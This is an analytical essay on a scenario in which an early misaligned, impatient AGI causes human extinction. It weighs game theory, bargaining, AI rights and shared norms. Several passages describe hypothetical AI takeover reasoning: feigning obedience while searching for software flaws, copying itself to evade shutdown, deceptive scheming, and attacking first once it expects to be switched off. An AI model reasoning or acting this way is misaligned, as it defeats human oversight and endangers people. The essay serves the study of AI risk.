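# Human extinction caused by an early AGI that neither cooperates nor thinks far ahead

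## What the scenario claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. Some researchers think one of the first such systems could kill everyone. In one version of this scenario, a powerful but immature AGI pursues aims that its developers never intended. It makes no bargains with people or breaks the ones it makes, and it either cannot foresee what happens later or gives it little weight. It nevertheless has the means to kill everyone and uses them.

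The scenario has no settled name, and no single author has argued for all of it. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued for one part in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). He holds that early AGIs able to reason about the hard sciences at a human level will, by default, not value human survival and will be strong enough to end it. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how humanity could go extinct by losing control of one of the first few AGIs. He distinguished this from a slower process in which automated industries gradually stop serving people until everyone is dead. Neither writer says the AGI must be immature. The pseudonymous writer yrimon comes closer to the full scenario in *Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, arguing that AGIs well short of superintelligence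 (AI far beyond the best human minds) may become deadly before anyone builds a stronger one.

### Four conditions

Put together, the scenario requires four things of an early AGI:

1. It is misaligned, which means that it pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject.
2. It is not cooperative. It lacks the disposition or the skill to reach agreements, keep them, and hold back from harming others for gain.
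3. It is impatient, or it foresees consequences poorly.
4. It is nevertheless able to kill everyone.

A misaligned AGI could in principle still cooperate, just as a company's competitors honour their contracts with it despite having aims it would reject. *The Value Learning Problem*, an earlier MIRI paper that Bensinger quotes, says that agents of similar strength have reasons to trade and compromise, while a much stronger agent may do better by taking what it wants. So an AGI might fail to cooperate because it has no disposition to, or because it no longer needs anyone's agreement. The scenario's second condition concerns the disposition, and it can hold even where a deal would have served the AGI better.

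### Planning horizon and patience

"Long-term thinking" can mean an ability or a preference. The ability is a system's planning horizon, or how long and complex a plan it can carry out. The preference is its patience, or how much it cares about later outcomes compared with immediate ones.

Economists represent patience with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. An outcome worth V today is worth δ^t × V if it arrives t years from now. An outcome twenty years away keeps about 82 percent of its value if δ is 0.99 a year, and less than a millionth if δ is 0.5.

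A system can have a long planning horizon and almost no patience, or the reverse. A trading system might be able to plan and carry out a five-year campaign to buy up an industry, yet aim only for the largest possible balance at tonight's close. It would abandon the campaign for a small gain this afternoon. A forest management system might give the year 2300 the same weight as next week, yet lose track of any job with more than a dozen steps. It would be almost perfectly patient but could do very little for the distant future.

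The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar distinction in a 2025 essay on the conditions under which an AI system would seek power against its developers' wishes. What he calls agency prerequisites include the ability to plan and "execution coherence", which means sticking to the plan the system chose. People who resolve to go to the gym every day often lack this. The motivation prerequisites include concern for consequences over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. A system that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes may not have time to benefit from stolen computers.

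Developers have more reason to build systems that plan well than systems that care about the distant future. As Carlsmith points out, companies want systems that can finish a week-long coding project or run an experiment, so they train for planning and execution. He sees no strong commercial argument for systems that care about outcomes over unlimited time, although some jobs, such as helping a company grow over five years, require a fair amount of patience. A model trained to be harmless might also come to care about preventing harm in the distant future without developers intending it, and Carlsmith thinks this arguably happened with Anthropic's Claude in an experiment by Anthropic and Redwood Research. Still, if he is right about the incentives, an early AGI that plans well and cares mostly about the near term is a fairly natural result of commercial training.

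The third and fourth conditions are in tension. The third takes away some form of long-term thinking, but killing everyone seems to require a long planning horizon. An AGI would probably have to escape notice, obtain materials or control of machines, prepare a weapon and reach people on every continent, and a mistake at any stage could end the attempt.

How serious the conflict is depends on what the AGI lacks. If it lacks patience, it may still be capable of the attack, but it is unclear why it would spend this year on a project that pays off in a later year it hardly cares about. Carlsmith expects the most dangerous power grabs to need "a decent amount of patience" for this reason. He adds that the amount depends on how fast a system can gain power and use it. A fast enough attack needs hardly any patience. If an AGI values a prize half as much for each year of delay (δ = 0.5), a prize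 three years away keeps an eighth of its value, while one three weeks away keeps about 96 percent.

An AGI that lacks foresight may have a motive to attack, but it is unclear how it could succeed. The scenario is coherent only if the AGI's foresight is uneven, good enough to complete the attack but too poor to recognize what it would lose afterwards. Most of the disagreement about the scenario is over whether such an AGI is likely.

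### Why misaligned aims would endanger people

*Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), by DeepMind's safety team, groups the causes of misalignment under two main headings, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. In specification gaming, the training signal rewards something other than what the developers wanted. For example, if a system is rewarded when a sensor shows that a room is at a set temperature, it may learn to tamper with the sensor. In goal misgeneralization, a system behaves well during training but has learned a goal that diverges from the intended one in new situations.

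Neither failure alone gives a system a reason to harm anyone. The reason usually given is instrumental convergence, the idea that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, because those help with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), and his list of intermediate goals includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. A system that people can switch off or retrain will achieve less of whatever it aims at, so freedom from interference is also useful to it.

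In his contribution to the DeepMind review, Rohin Shah considers a system that ranks plans by the number of paperclips they produce. One plan is to print a meaningless string forever, which produces no extra paperclips. Another is to order a million paperclips from the designer's bank account, after which the designers notice and turn the system off. In a third plan, the system obeys while secretly searching for software flaws, copies itself into other data centers, makes sure nobody can shut it down, and then makes paperclips on an astronomical scale. The third plan scores highest by far, and similar plans score highest for any goal that could be achieved much better with more resources.

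Shah's example assumes that the system counts paperclips made well into the future. A system that counted only this week's paperclips would just order a million.

Bensinger explained why the convergent goals might lead an AGI to kill humans. Humans could threaten its plans, and they use, and are made of, resources it could put to other uses. With most goals that give human welfare no weight, an AGI would therefore have reason to kill all humans if an easy and reliable way to do it appeared. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* to explain why an AI merely indifferent to humanity would still destroy it.

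Carlsmith thinks people often lean on instrumental convergence too loosely, and he includes some of his own earlier work in the complaint. Showing that power would be useful to a system does not show that the system will try to seize it. He compares the choice to that of an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking the payment system, with even odds of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money given that she would have to live on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. Carlsmith calls the four factors satisfaction, ambition, inhibition and failure aversion. He gives no formula, but if p is the chance of success, an AI would go ahead roughly when

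p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction.

Most of these considerations matter little for an AI so strong that it could take over easily and by many routes, because failure is too unlikely to worry about and the AI can pick a route it has no inhibitions against. An early AGI would probably face worse odds, so all four factors count, and its immaturity changes them in different directions. An uncooperative AGI has little inhibition about deceiving or killing people. An impatient one cares less about both rewards and punishments that arrive late. One with poor foresight may badly misjudge p and attempt something that a better forecaster would not.

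### Takeover, mass death and extinction

Seeking power, getting it and causing a catastrophe with it are separate steps. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini examine the reasons for expecting each in turn. Takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power from humans against their will, is also different from extinction, in which every human dies. An AI could take over and leave people alive without any say in their future, or it could cause extinction without ever governing anything, for instance by releasing a pathogen that nobody survives.

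Writers on AI risk often have different outcomes in mind, so the probabilities they give are not always probabilities of extinction. Carlsmith's 2021 report, as the *Threat Model Literature Review* summarizes it, makes a six-claim argument that ends in the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, and none of the claims requires that everyone die. Yrimon cites a definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that counts an AGI as safe if it has less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. An AGI could fail that test while leaving most of humanity alive.

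Extinction is the hardest of the three to bring about, because it requires killing even the last survivors in remote places and shelters. A reader who replied to the short forum essay *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* observed that an AGI would only have to damage society enough to stop people bothering it, and would then be in no hurry to hunt down the rest. This applies even more to an impatient AGI, which has less reason to spend years on people who no longer threaten it. Such an AGI would more plausibly cause extinction by a method that reaches everyone without further effort, or by destroying something the survivors need to live.

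### How the scenario differs from patient scheming

The DeepMind review covers ten accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a comparably permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In eight of them the danger comes from AI systems that seek power, and several of those systems scheme patiently. In Ajeya Cotra's account, a model called Alex becomes a skilled planner with long-term goals, realizes that it is in training, and behaves well while humans are in control. In one of Paul Christiano's accounts, a system that seeks influence does what its overseers ask while it is weak, because that is how it gains influence. Evan Hubinger compares a deceptive model to a Blaise Pascal who does not care about the Bible but behaves well to stay out of Hell. Michael Cohen and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent plans over the long term, and the reviewers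 object that this is far from obvious.

A patient schemer would obey for a long time to gain a large prize later. An AGI with a low discount factor (δ), which gives little weight to future rewards, would refuse that trade. It would tend to take what it could as soon as it could, which might expose it early or lead it to strike early.

Of the eight accounts, Soares's "sharp left turn" is the most compatible with an immature AGI. A system becomes so capable in physics, bioengineering and psychology that it threatens the whole world largely on its own, just as the methods for keeping it aligned stop working. As the review summarizes it, the scenario doesn't require the system to have waited for the right moment to act. In the remaining two accounts, one by Critch and one by Christiano, whole economies of AI systems drift away from human interests, and no single AGI is responsible.

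*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, written during an internship at EffiSciences, finds the review's categories for the technical causes of misalignment too coarse for some of the accounts. Richard Ngo, whose account is among the ten, later proposed a different way of sorting threats in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. He starts from the group of humans and AIs that is trying to grab power, and he treats a misaligned AI on a stray server as a very different threat from one that serves a million users or runs throughout a major military. This distinction bears directly on the fourth condition, because an AGI that already operates weapons needs a much shorter plan, and therefore much less foresight, than one that must first escape from a laboratory.

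### Five positions

The arguments about the scenario fall into five positions:

- A far-sighted AGI would bargain with humans because it expects to go on dealing with them, and *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do* makes a related case for coexistence from game theory and evolutionary biology.
- Humans would survive because an AGI shared certain norms with them, of the kind that Critch explores in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), or because it had a slight concern for them, meaning a motive to keep them alive that is worth only a tiny share of its resources.
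- Foresight makes a misaligned AGI more dangerous, a view that draws support from Carlsmith's prerequisites for seeking power.
- An immature AGI would strike before a mature one existed, as yrimon fears.
- An AGI without foresight could not kill everyone, a view that gains force if, as another reader of *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* suspected, the first AGIs turn out to be poor at forming and executing long-term plans.

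## The case that a far-sighted AGI would bargain with humans

A misaligned AGI might refrain from attacking people because it expected to gain more from dealing with them for years than from one successful attack. It would have to be patient to make that choice, and game theory gives a rough estimate of how patient.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat, without knowing what the other will do. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by cheating whatever the other does, getting 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other cheats. So two self-interested players both cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

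Things can go better if the same two players keep meeting. Each can cooperate for as long as the other does, and cheat in every later round once the other has cheated. Let T be the gain from cheating a cooperator, R the reward for cooperating, and P the payoff in each round after trust has broken down. If a player discounts each successive round by δ, endless cooperation is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

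A player who cheats now gets T once and P in every round after that, which is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A player with a δ of 0.9 values cooperation at 30 and cheating at 14, so it cooperates. A player with a δ of 0.3 values them at about 4.3 and 5.4, so it cheats.

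Patience makes cooperation possible here but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to cheat, both will cheat however patient they are.

For cooperation to last, the players must also expect to meet again. If each round has only a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, a player with a δ of 0.9 has an effective δ of 0.45, which is below the threshold. This could matter for an early AGI, since developers often replace their models within months. Cooperation is even harder to sustain when the players know which round is last. If there are ten rounds, nobody can punish cheating in the tenth, so both players cheat in it. Cooperating in round nine then can't secure cooperation in round ten, so they cheat in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

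Above all, the result assumes that both players survive being cheated and can retaliate. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) lists three ways AI development already falls short of what stable cooperation needs. Even developers can't see what their systems want, the systems have no reason to think people are looking after their welfare, and they can't respond when people cheat them.

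### Why both sides might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein applied this kind of game to humans and a misaligned AGI. Their AGI can reason strategically and has what they call moderate power, meaning it might defeat humanity but would run a real risk in trying. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Each pair of payoffs below lists the humans' payoff first.

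| | AGI attacks | AGI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore AGI** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

These payoffs are a thousand times those of the ordinary dilemma. But an attack ends the game, leaving no later round in which to retaliate, so the threshold of 0.5 does not apply and both sides attack.

For humans, attacking means switching the AGI off, retraining it or controlling it completely. Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes humans towards attacking. An AGI is its developer's property, and a system that shares 40 percent of the developer's goals is worth much less to the developer than a replacement that shares 80 percent. The developer therefore has a strong reason to shut it down, and police and governments would help if it resisted. An AGI that foresaw this would want to attack first and on a large scale, because killing only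 the developer's chief executive would bring reprisals from everyone else.

In their model, Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking is better than having to defend, and that war destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over. They acknowledge that different payoffs would produce different games. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AGI with punishment doesn't help, since it already expects people to switch it off. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only with the right payoffs. In one version, humans make the AGI work for them but don't delete it. The AGI gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from rebelling, and humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get from leaving it alone. If the payoff for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement works. Humans would have to give up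 at least 1,000 to keep the AGI obedient, so they would keep at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get from leaving it alone.

### Trade in place of a treaty

Salib and Goldstein reject the obvious solution, a contract in which both sides promise not to attack, because no court could enforce it. If the AGI broke the contract, there might be no courts left and nobody to bring the case.

Courts can enforce smaller agreements, though. An AGI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time for its own projects. Salib and Goldstein would give AGIs the right to make contracts like this, to own what they earn, and to sue people who injure them or damage their property. Corporations already have all three rights.

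In their model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000 but can happen only once, while the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than it could have won by attacking. Humans therefore also have a reason to respect the AGI's rights.

Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of this calculation and write that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only if the AGI is patient enough. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994 per trade, or about 0.80 per year with one trade a day. An AGI with a yearly δ of 0.9 would value the trades at about 10,400 and keep trading, while one with a yearly δ of 0.5 would value them at about 1,600 and attack. The payoffs are only illustrative, so the exact threshold matters little, but an impatient AGI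 could easily fall below it.

Trade makes peace stable, but mutual attack remains stable too, so a patient AGI might still attack if it expected humans to attack first. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while people could still force AI systems to work without pay. Giving up that advantage would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than an announcement.

The plan also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that AGIs may eventually do every job better than humans, and they answer with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of billable time. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AGI obsessed with finding prime numbers might likewise pay people to maintain its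 servers, because any computing power it used to pilot repair robots would be unavailable for the search.

The case for bargaining works only if the AGI is short of something that people don't need much of themselves, such as specialized computer chips. People need a lot of energy, so Salib and Goldstein expect an AGI short of it to seize the power supply and let people starve.

### Why a settlement might beat a war

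Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, thinks a misaligned AGI would be more likely to negotiate with people than to fight them, mainly because wars usually leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which two equally matched sides could fight a war that would destroy 20 percent of the resources in dispute. Each side can expect 40 percent of the original total from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than that.

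Rational parties still go to war sometimes, and Barnett names three main reasons. They may be unsure of each other's strength, be unable to commit to an agreement, or want something they cannot divide. He sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between humans and an AGI.

He is probably right about division, since land, energy and computing power can all be shared. It is less clear that he is right about uncertainty. An AGI could demonstrate its strength, but a convincing demonstration might do serious harm or lose it the advantage of surprise. Commitment is the hardest of the three problems, and the main objection to the bargaining case concerns it. Barnett does not treat a settlement as certain, and gives a chance of around 5 percent that misaligned AGI causes extinction if AI transforms the economy this century.

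A settlement might also leave people badly off. An AGI has no selfish reason to concede more than it would expect to lose by going to war. Suppose it had a 99 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed 1 percent of the resources at stake. It could expect to get about 98 percent of them by fighting, so people could bargain for about 2 percent at most. Barnett has suggested that even a very small share could leave people well off, which might be true in a vastly larger economy. But people would find it hard to live on such a small share of Earth in the early years. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, today's population would cover roughly 4 percent of the land, and farming now takes up about a third of it.

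*What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do* draws on biology and history to reach a conclusion similar to Barnett's. It argues that groups with conflicting aims usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating their young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. People could wipe out many jellyfish but find it easier to swim somewhere else. Rival criminal gangs fight constantly but seldom annihilate each other, because the losing side becomes more desperate and harder to fight. The essay adds that an AGI able to kill everyone would also have become better at avoiding people and trading with them, so greater ability need not make extermination more likely.

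In most of these examples, the stronger party has little to gain from extermination. The essay concedes that people have harmed many rainforest species without hostility, by using the forest for something else. An AGI that wanted large amounts of land and energy would be in a similar position towards humans.

Human trade provides better evidence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These studies suggest that commerce gives people a stake in peace. But none of these groups could have killed off the other side and replaced its workers with copies of themselves, as an AGI might.

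### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when two sides would both gain from a bargain, but one of them will later be able to break it without penalty. MIRI argues in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that this rules out a lasting deal with an AI on its way to superintelligence. Suppose people who could still shut the AI down let it grow, in return for its promise to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that people would consider wonderful. Once it is a superintelligence, nobody can punish it for keeping everything.

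According to the formula for the repeated game, a stronger AGI must be more patient for cooperation to last. P is the AGI's payoff after trust has broken down, and it rises as the AGI gets stronger. With T = 5 and R = 3, raising P from 1 to 2 raises the necessary δ from 0.5 to about 0.67. If P is 2.9, the AGI needs a δ of about 0.95. Once P reaches 3, the AGI does as well without people's cooperation as with it, and no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation.

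A far-sighted AGI could keep every agreement while it was weak and break them all later. People could foresee this, which would give them a reason to attack while they still had the advantage. The AGI would expect that, so it would have a reason to attack first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a related game in which either side can destroy the other.

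People sometimes keep promises even when they could break them without punishment, but MIRI doubts that AIs would. It argues that because a good reputation brings benefits only much later, natural selection had trouble producing people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake. A general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve, and MIRI sees little reason to expect AI training to produce the same dislike. Even humans have often broken promises to much weaker groups. Europeans broke some of their treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, and drove them off land that those treaties had guaranteed.

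An AGI might nevertheless be sincere, and might even find a way to bind its future self. People would then have to tell a sincere AGI from a lying or mistaken one. If Anyone Builds It compares them to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer should be at least 80 percent sure it does. Assurances from the salesman don't help, because a dishonest salesman would give the same ones. An AGI could offer tools for inspecting its mind, but people would also have to know that the tools could be trusted.

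Two superintelligences might not have this difficulty. In a 2014 paper, MIRI researchers studied simple programs that could read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. People don't understand an AGI's mind well enough to do the same, since they would also need to know how it would reason after becoming far more intelligent.

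MIRI's argument is about superintelligence, and on the same page MIRI accepts that weaker AIs may keep their deals, especially if training has taught them to talk like honourable people. MIRI treats the later, smarter system as almost a different person, and notes that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. So the objection is much stronger against a permanent peace than against a deal that an early AGI can complete while it is still an early AGI.

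### Enforcement by others

One reply is that someone else could punish the AGI for breaking its word. Human courts could do this while the AGI was weak enough to need its bank account or its rented computers. *Against Coercion* (2026) considers a later stage, with several superintelligences, and proposes giving them legal ownership of their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing resources they run on. They would have a reason to uphold the system even after outgrowing human control, because it would protect them from each other.

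That is a plausible reason for AIs to want rules among themselves, but a much weaker reason to include humans. European governments often honoured one another's property claims in the Americas while disregarding those of the people already living there. A group of powerful AIs could likewise honour one another's claims and disregard those of humans.

Humans could also keep some means of retaliation. Salib and Goldstein point out that an off-switch would not have to be perfectly reliable. In their original game, an AGI that attacks while humans ignore it gets a payoff of 5,000, compared with 3,000 if it leaves them alone. If a switch had more than a 40 percent chance of stopping the attack and leaving the AGI with nothing, its expected payoff from attacking would fall below 3,000. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AGI took over. That would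 hurt the AGI far more than it would hurt people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware.

Some experts worry that giving AIs rights would make an off-switch illegal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict and that courts resolve this by balancing the rights against each other, so an AGI's rights would not have to rule out an emergency shutdown.

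### Deals that pay out early

Another way around the problem is to leave as little as possible for later. If an AGI delivers a vaccine today and receives its computing time today, neither side has to trust the other for long. The vaccine also keeps working even if the AGI turns hostile next year.

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes rewarding an AI almost immediately if it admits that it wants to disempower humans or help other AIs do so. Developers might reward it by running it slowly on a secure computer or by spending money on a cause it cares about. They would not give it free control of anything it could use in a takeover. Such offers would suit an AI that cares mostly about the near term, because it would not have to wait for its reward.

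These deals could therefore work with an AGI too impatient for ordinary repeated cooperation. The AGI would still need to be cooperative enough to negotiate. It might also keep quiet if it expected its developer to train later models in the same way and hoped that one of them would share its aims, since a confession would lead the developer to change the training.

### Promises to AIs that cooperate

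The same proposal would have people promise much larger rewards for later, after they had solved the alignment problem and become rich enough to pay cheaply. By then they might also have the tools to work out which earlier AIs had really cooperated. An AI would cooperate if

U(compensation) × p > [U(takeover) − U(compensation)] × d,

where U is how much the AI values an outcome, p is the chance that humans stay in control and d is how much the AI's own defection would raise the chance that they lose. The formula makes most sense if p is the chance that humans win even when this AI works against them.

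Suppose an AI values takeover at 100 and the promised compensation at 20. If it is a minor player, p might be 0.7 and d only 0.01. The left side is then 14 and the right side 0.8, so it cooperates. If it is strong enough that p is 0.1 and d is 0.6, the left side falls to 2, the right side rises to 48, and it defects. The strong AI would still cooperate if the compensation gave it nearly everything it wanted. If it valued the compensation at 90, the left side would be 9 and the right side 6. But if it thought people had only a 50% chance of keeping their promise, the offer would be worth 45 to it, and it would defect again.

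So the AI has to trust people as well. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* recommends written commitments, a dedicated fund, and a record of paying AIs that come forward. People have already given AIs some reason for distrust. In 2024, some users found that ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers if they promised it $2,000, and they made the promise with no intention of paying. *If Anyone Builds It* condemns this, even though it says ChatGPT probably isn't sentient and advises against relying on deals with a future superintelligence.

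The compensation proposal offers a guess that such promises matter perhaps 100 to 1,000 times less than alignment research, and it warns against relying on them. The promises are meant for AIs of roughly human ability that cannot take over alone, and they work best on AIs whose desire for resources is quickly satisfied.

### What survives when the AGI is far stronger

Human courts would be the first protection to fail, because an AGI that could defeat everyone could ignore their judgments. An off-switch or a threat to destroy chips would work only until the AGI could block it. Other AIs might still enforce a bargain if they were strong enough and had some reason to protect humans.

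Early payments would still be of limited use. People would keep the medicines, and the AGI's completed safety research might help them build a safer successor. But a completed trade gives the AGI no reason not to attack afterwards. Promises of later compensation would mostly fail, since a very strong AGI could take what it wanted instead of waiting for people to hand it over. The exception is an AGI that people could satisfy almost completely.

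Salib and Goldstein are most confident in the argument from trade. They concede that an all-powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, but argue that comparative advantage could give AIs a reason to trade until they were very powerful. To disregard the losses from war, an AGI would need cheap weapons that killed people before they could respond and left everything else intact. That standard is less demanding than they suggest, because a sufficiently lethal engineered pathogen would come close to meeting it.

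Comparative advantage also explains only why a strong party can gain more by trading with a weak one than by having nothing to do with it. It does not show that trading is better than taking the weak party's land and power stations and building machines to do its work. Until an AGI has such machines, killing everyone would leave it without the people who run its power plants and repair its servers. If that reduced the payoff from a one-sided attack from 5,000 to 2,500, leaving people alone would be the better choice even in a single round, as long as the AGI did not expect them to attack. The AGI would need little patience, but it would have to realize how much it depended on people.

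## The case that shared norms or slight concern would keep humans alive

An AGI whose machines could run its power plants and repair its servers would no longer need people, and people would have little left to bargain with. It might still leave them alive, either because it accepted a norm against destroying other civilizations or because it cared slightly about people and sparing them would take almost none of its resources.

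### Norms between civilizations that never meet

*Acausal normalcy* (Andrew Critch, 2023) explains how strangers could come to share norms. It begins with acausal trade, an exchange between parties that cannot affect each other. Suppose people like happy animals, and a civilization too far away to contact likes beautiful paperclips. If each could work out how the other reasons, people might make some paperclips because they expect the aliens to look after some animals in return, even though neither side would ever see what the other did.

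In stories about acausal trade, each side usually runs a simulation of the other, which has to contain a simulation of the first side, and so on without end. Critch thinks it is cheaper for each side to write a proof about the other, because a proof can stop. He cites a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement "everyone follows the norm", and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose everyone will follow the norm once they can prove that a proof of x would make x true. In symbols,

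□(□x → x) → x.

The lemma shows that x then follows. If x is provable, so is the weaker statement □x → x, and by the assumption above, x is then true. This reasoning proves □x → x. Everyone now has the proof they were waiting for, so they all follow the norm without anyone having to go first. The FairBot programs cooperate through similar reasoning.

Critch thinks a civilization would gain more by working out what civilizations in general would value or tolerate than by arranging such trades one at a time. He regards human moral philosophy as a rough attempt at this. He thinks the work would likely lead to a norm of respecting boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Under this norm, for example, aliens should get humanity's consent before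 visiting Earth. An AGI that followed the norm would be very unlikely to dismantle the planet while people lived on it.

### The stealing example

Critch made a more detailed argument in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. It builds on the work of Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking to each other. Suppose two people agree to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day, but the phone network fails before they settle on a place or time. Critch guesses that most people would go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each would expect the other to expect it. He thinks people would be more confident if ten strangers had to meet, because the most common choice in a large group is easier to predict than one person's choice.

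He then imagines putting a moral question to a much larger group of intelligent beings, drawn from every plausible kind of civilization. They have no shared history and cannot confer. Each must say whether stealing is good or bad, while trying to give the most common answer. Stealing here means taking resources across another agent's boundary without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. "Bad" means only that stealing counts against a plan, so it might still be justified in an emergency.

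The argument has five steps:

1. It is easy to see why a civilization would have a norm against stealing. Anything that makes plans needs some assurance about which resources it will have, whether it is a cell, a company or a planet.
2. It is hard to imagine a civilization flourishing under the norm that stealing is good. Its members would have to spend much of what they had on guarding the rest.
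3. This difference is easy to notice. One answer has a short, general argument behind it, and the other needs contrived circumstances.
4. All the participants want to match the others, and they expect the others to notice the difference too. They therefore settle on the answer with the short argument.
5. "Bad" is therefore the most common answer.

Critch thinks the same reasoning would lead the group to say that it is bad for one civilization to destroy another, and bad to permanently rule out cooperating with humans or with AIs.

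Some civilizations might forbid theft at home and encourage it abroad. Critch replies that these civilizations already recognize the norm against theft among their own members, and that theft between groups damages the larger group they belong to, just as theft between members damages a single group. A reader objected that such a civilization would treat theft from members and theft from outsiders as separate questions, and would expect everyone to agree that stealing from outsiders is good.

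Another commenter, Wei Dai, said that when he writes software with AI agents, he often shuts one down and takes back its computing resources. A civilization of many agents, all serving one superintelligence, might do this constantly and never think of stealing as a moral question. Critch answered that his argument requires only that civilizations could work out what they would agree on about stealing if they tried, not that they are actually trying. But a misaligned AGI might build something close to the civilization Wei Dai described. If such civilizations are common, the short argument against stealing may be much less obvious to civilizations as a whole than it is to people.

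### Recognizing a norm and following it

Critch distinguishes between recognizing a norm (knowing that it would be the common answer), endorsing it (telling others that it is good) and adhering to it (acting on it). He has known communities where everybody would have picked "bad" as the expected answer about premarital sex, though most of them were having it. An AGI could likewise kill everyone even though it knew that nearly every civilization would condemn destroying another and had argued eloquently for that view.

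Critch wrote in 2023 that he strongly suspected AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms, and in 2026 that Schelling morality would not necessarily control AIs, since it does not control humans. But he thinks an AGI would have reasons to follow them. Following them would make it easier to predict, so others would be more willing to work with it. It would also avoid the ongoing burden of hostile relationships, and any civilization watching Earth would have less reason to treat it as a threat.

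A mature AGI might find those reasons persuasive, but an immature one could fail to see them or to care. Critch gives an example in which 10 percent of the group says "good" for a simple reason, 20 percent says "bad" for a simple reason, and 70 percent says "good" for a reason that is hard to understand. Someone who understood only the simple reasons would guess "bad" and be wrong. Poor foresight could cause similar mistakes on difficult questions, but it is less likely to cause one about killing, because the argument against killing is short and today's language models can already reproduce it.

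Impatience is a bigger obstacle. Suppose an AGI expects to be rewarded for good behavior when it meets another civilization a million years from now. With a δ of 0.999 a year, which is very patient by human standards, it would value that reward at less than one part in 10^400 of its full value. Acausal reasons don't depend on a future meeting, but they apply only if the AGI cares about what happens in places it will never see. An AGI concerned only with its own servers over the next month has neither kind of reason to behave well.

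### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers whether such norms might have powerful supporters. His "cosmic host" is the being or group of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of galaxy-spanning civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a simulation that humans live in. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because it could exist in several ways. For instance, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilizations even if they were extremely rare.

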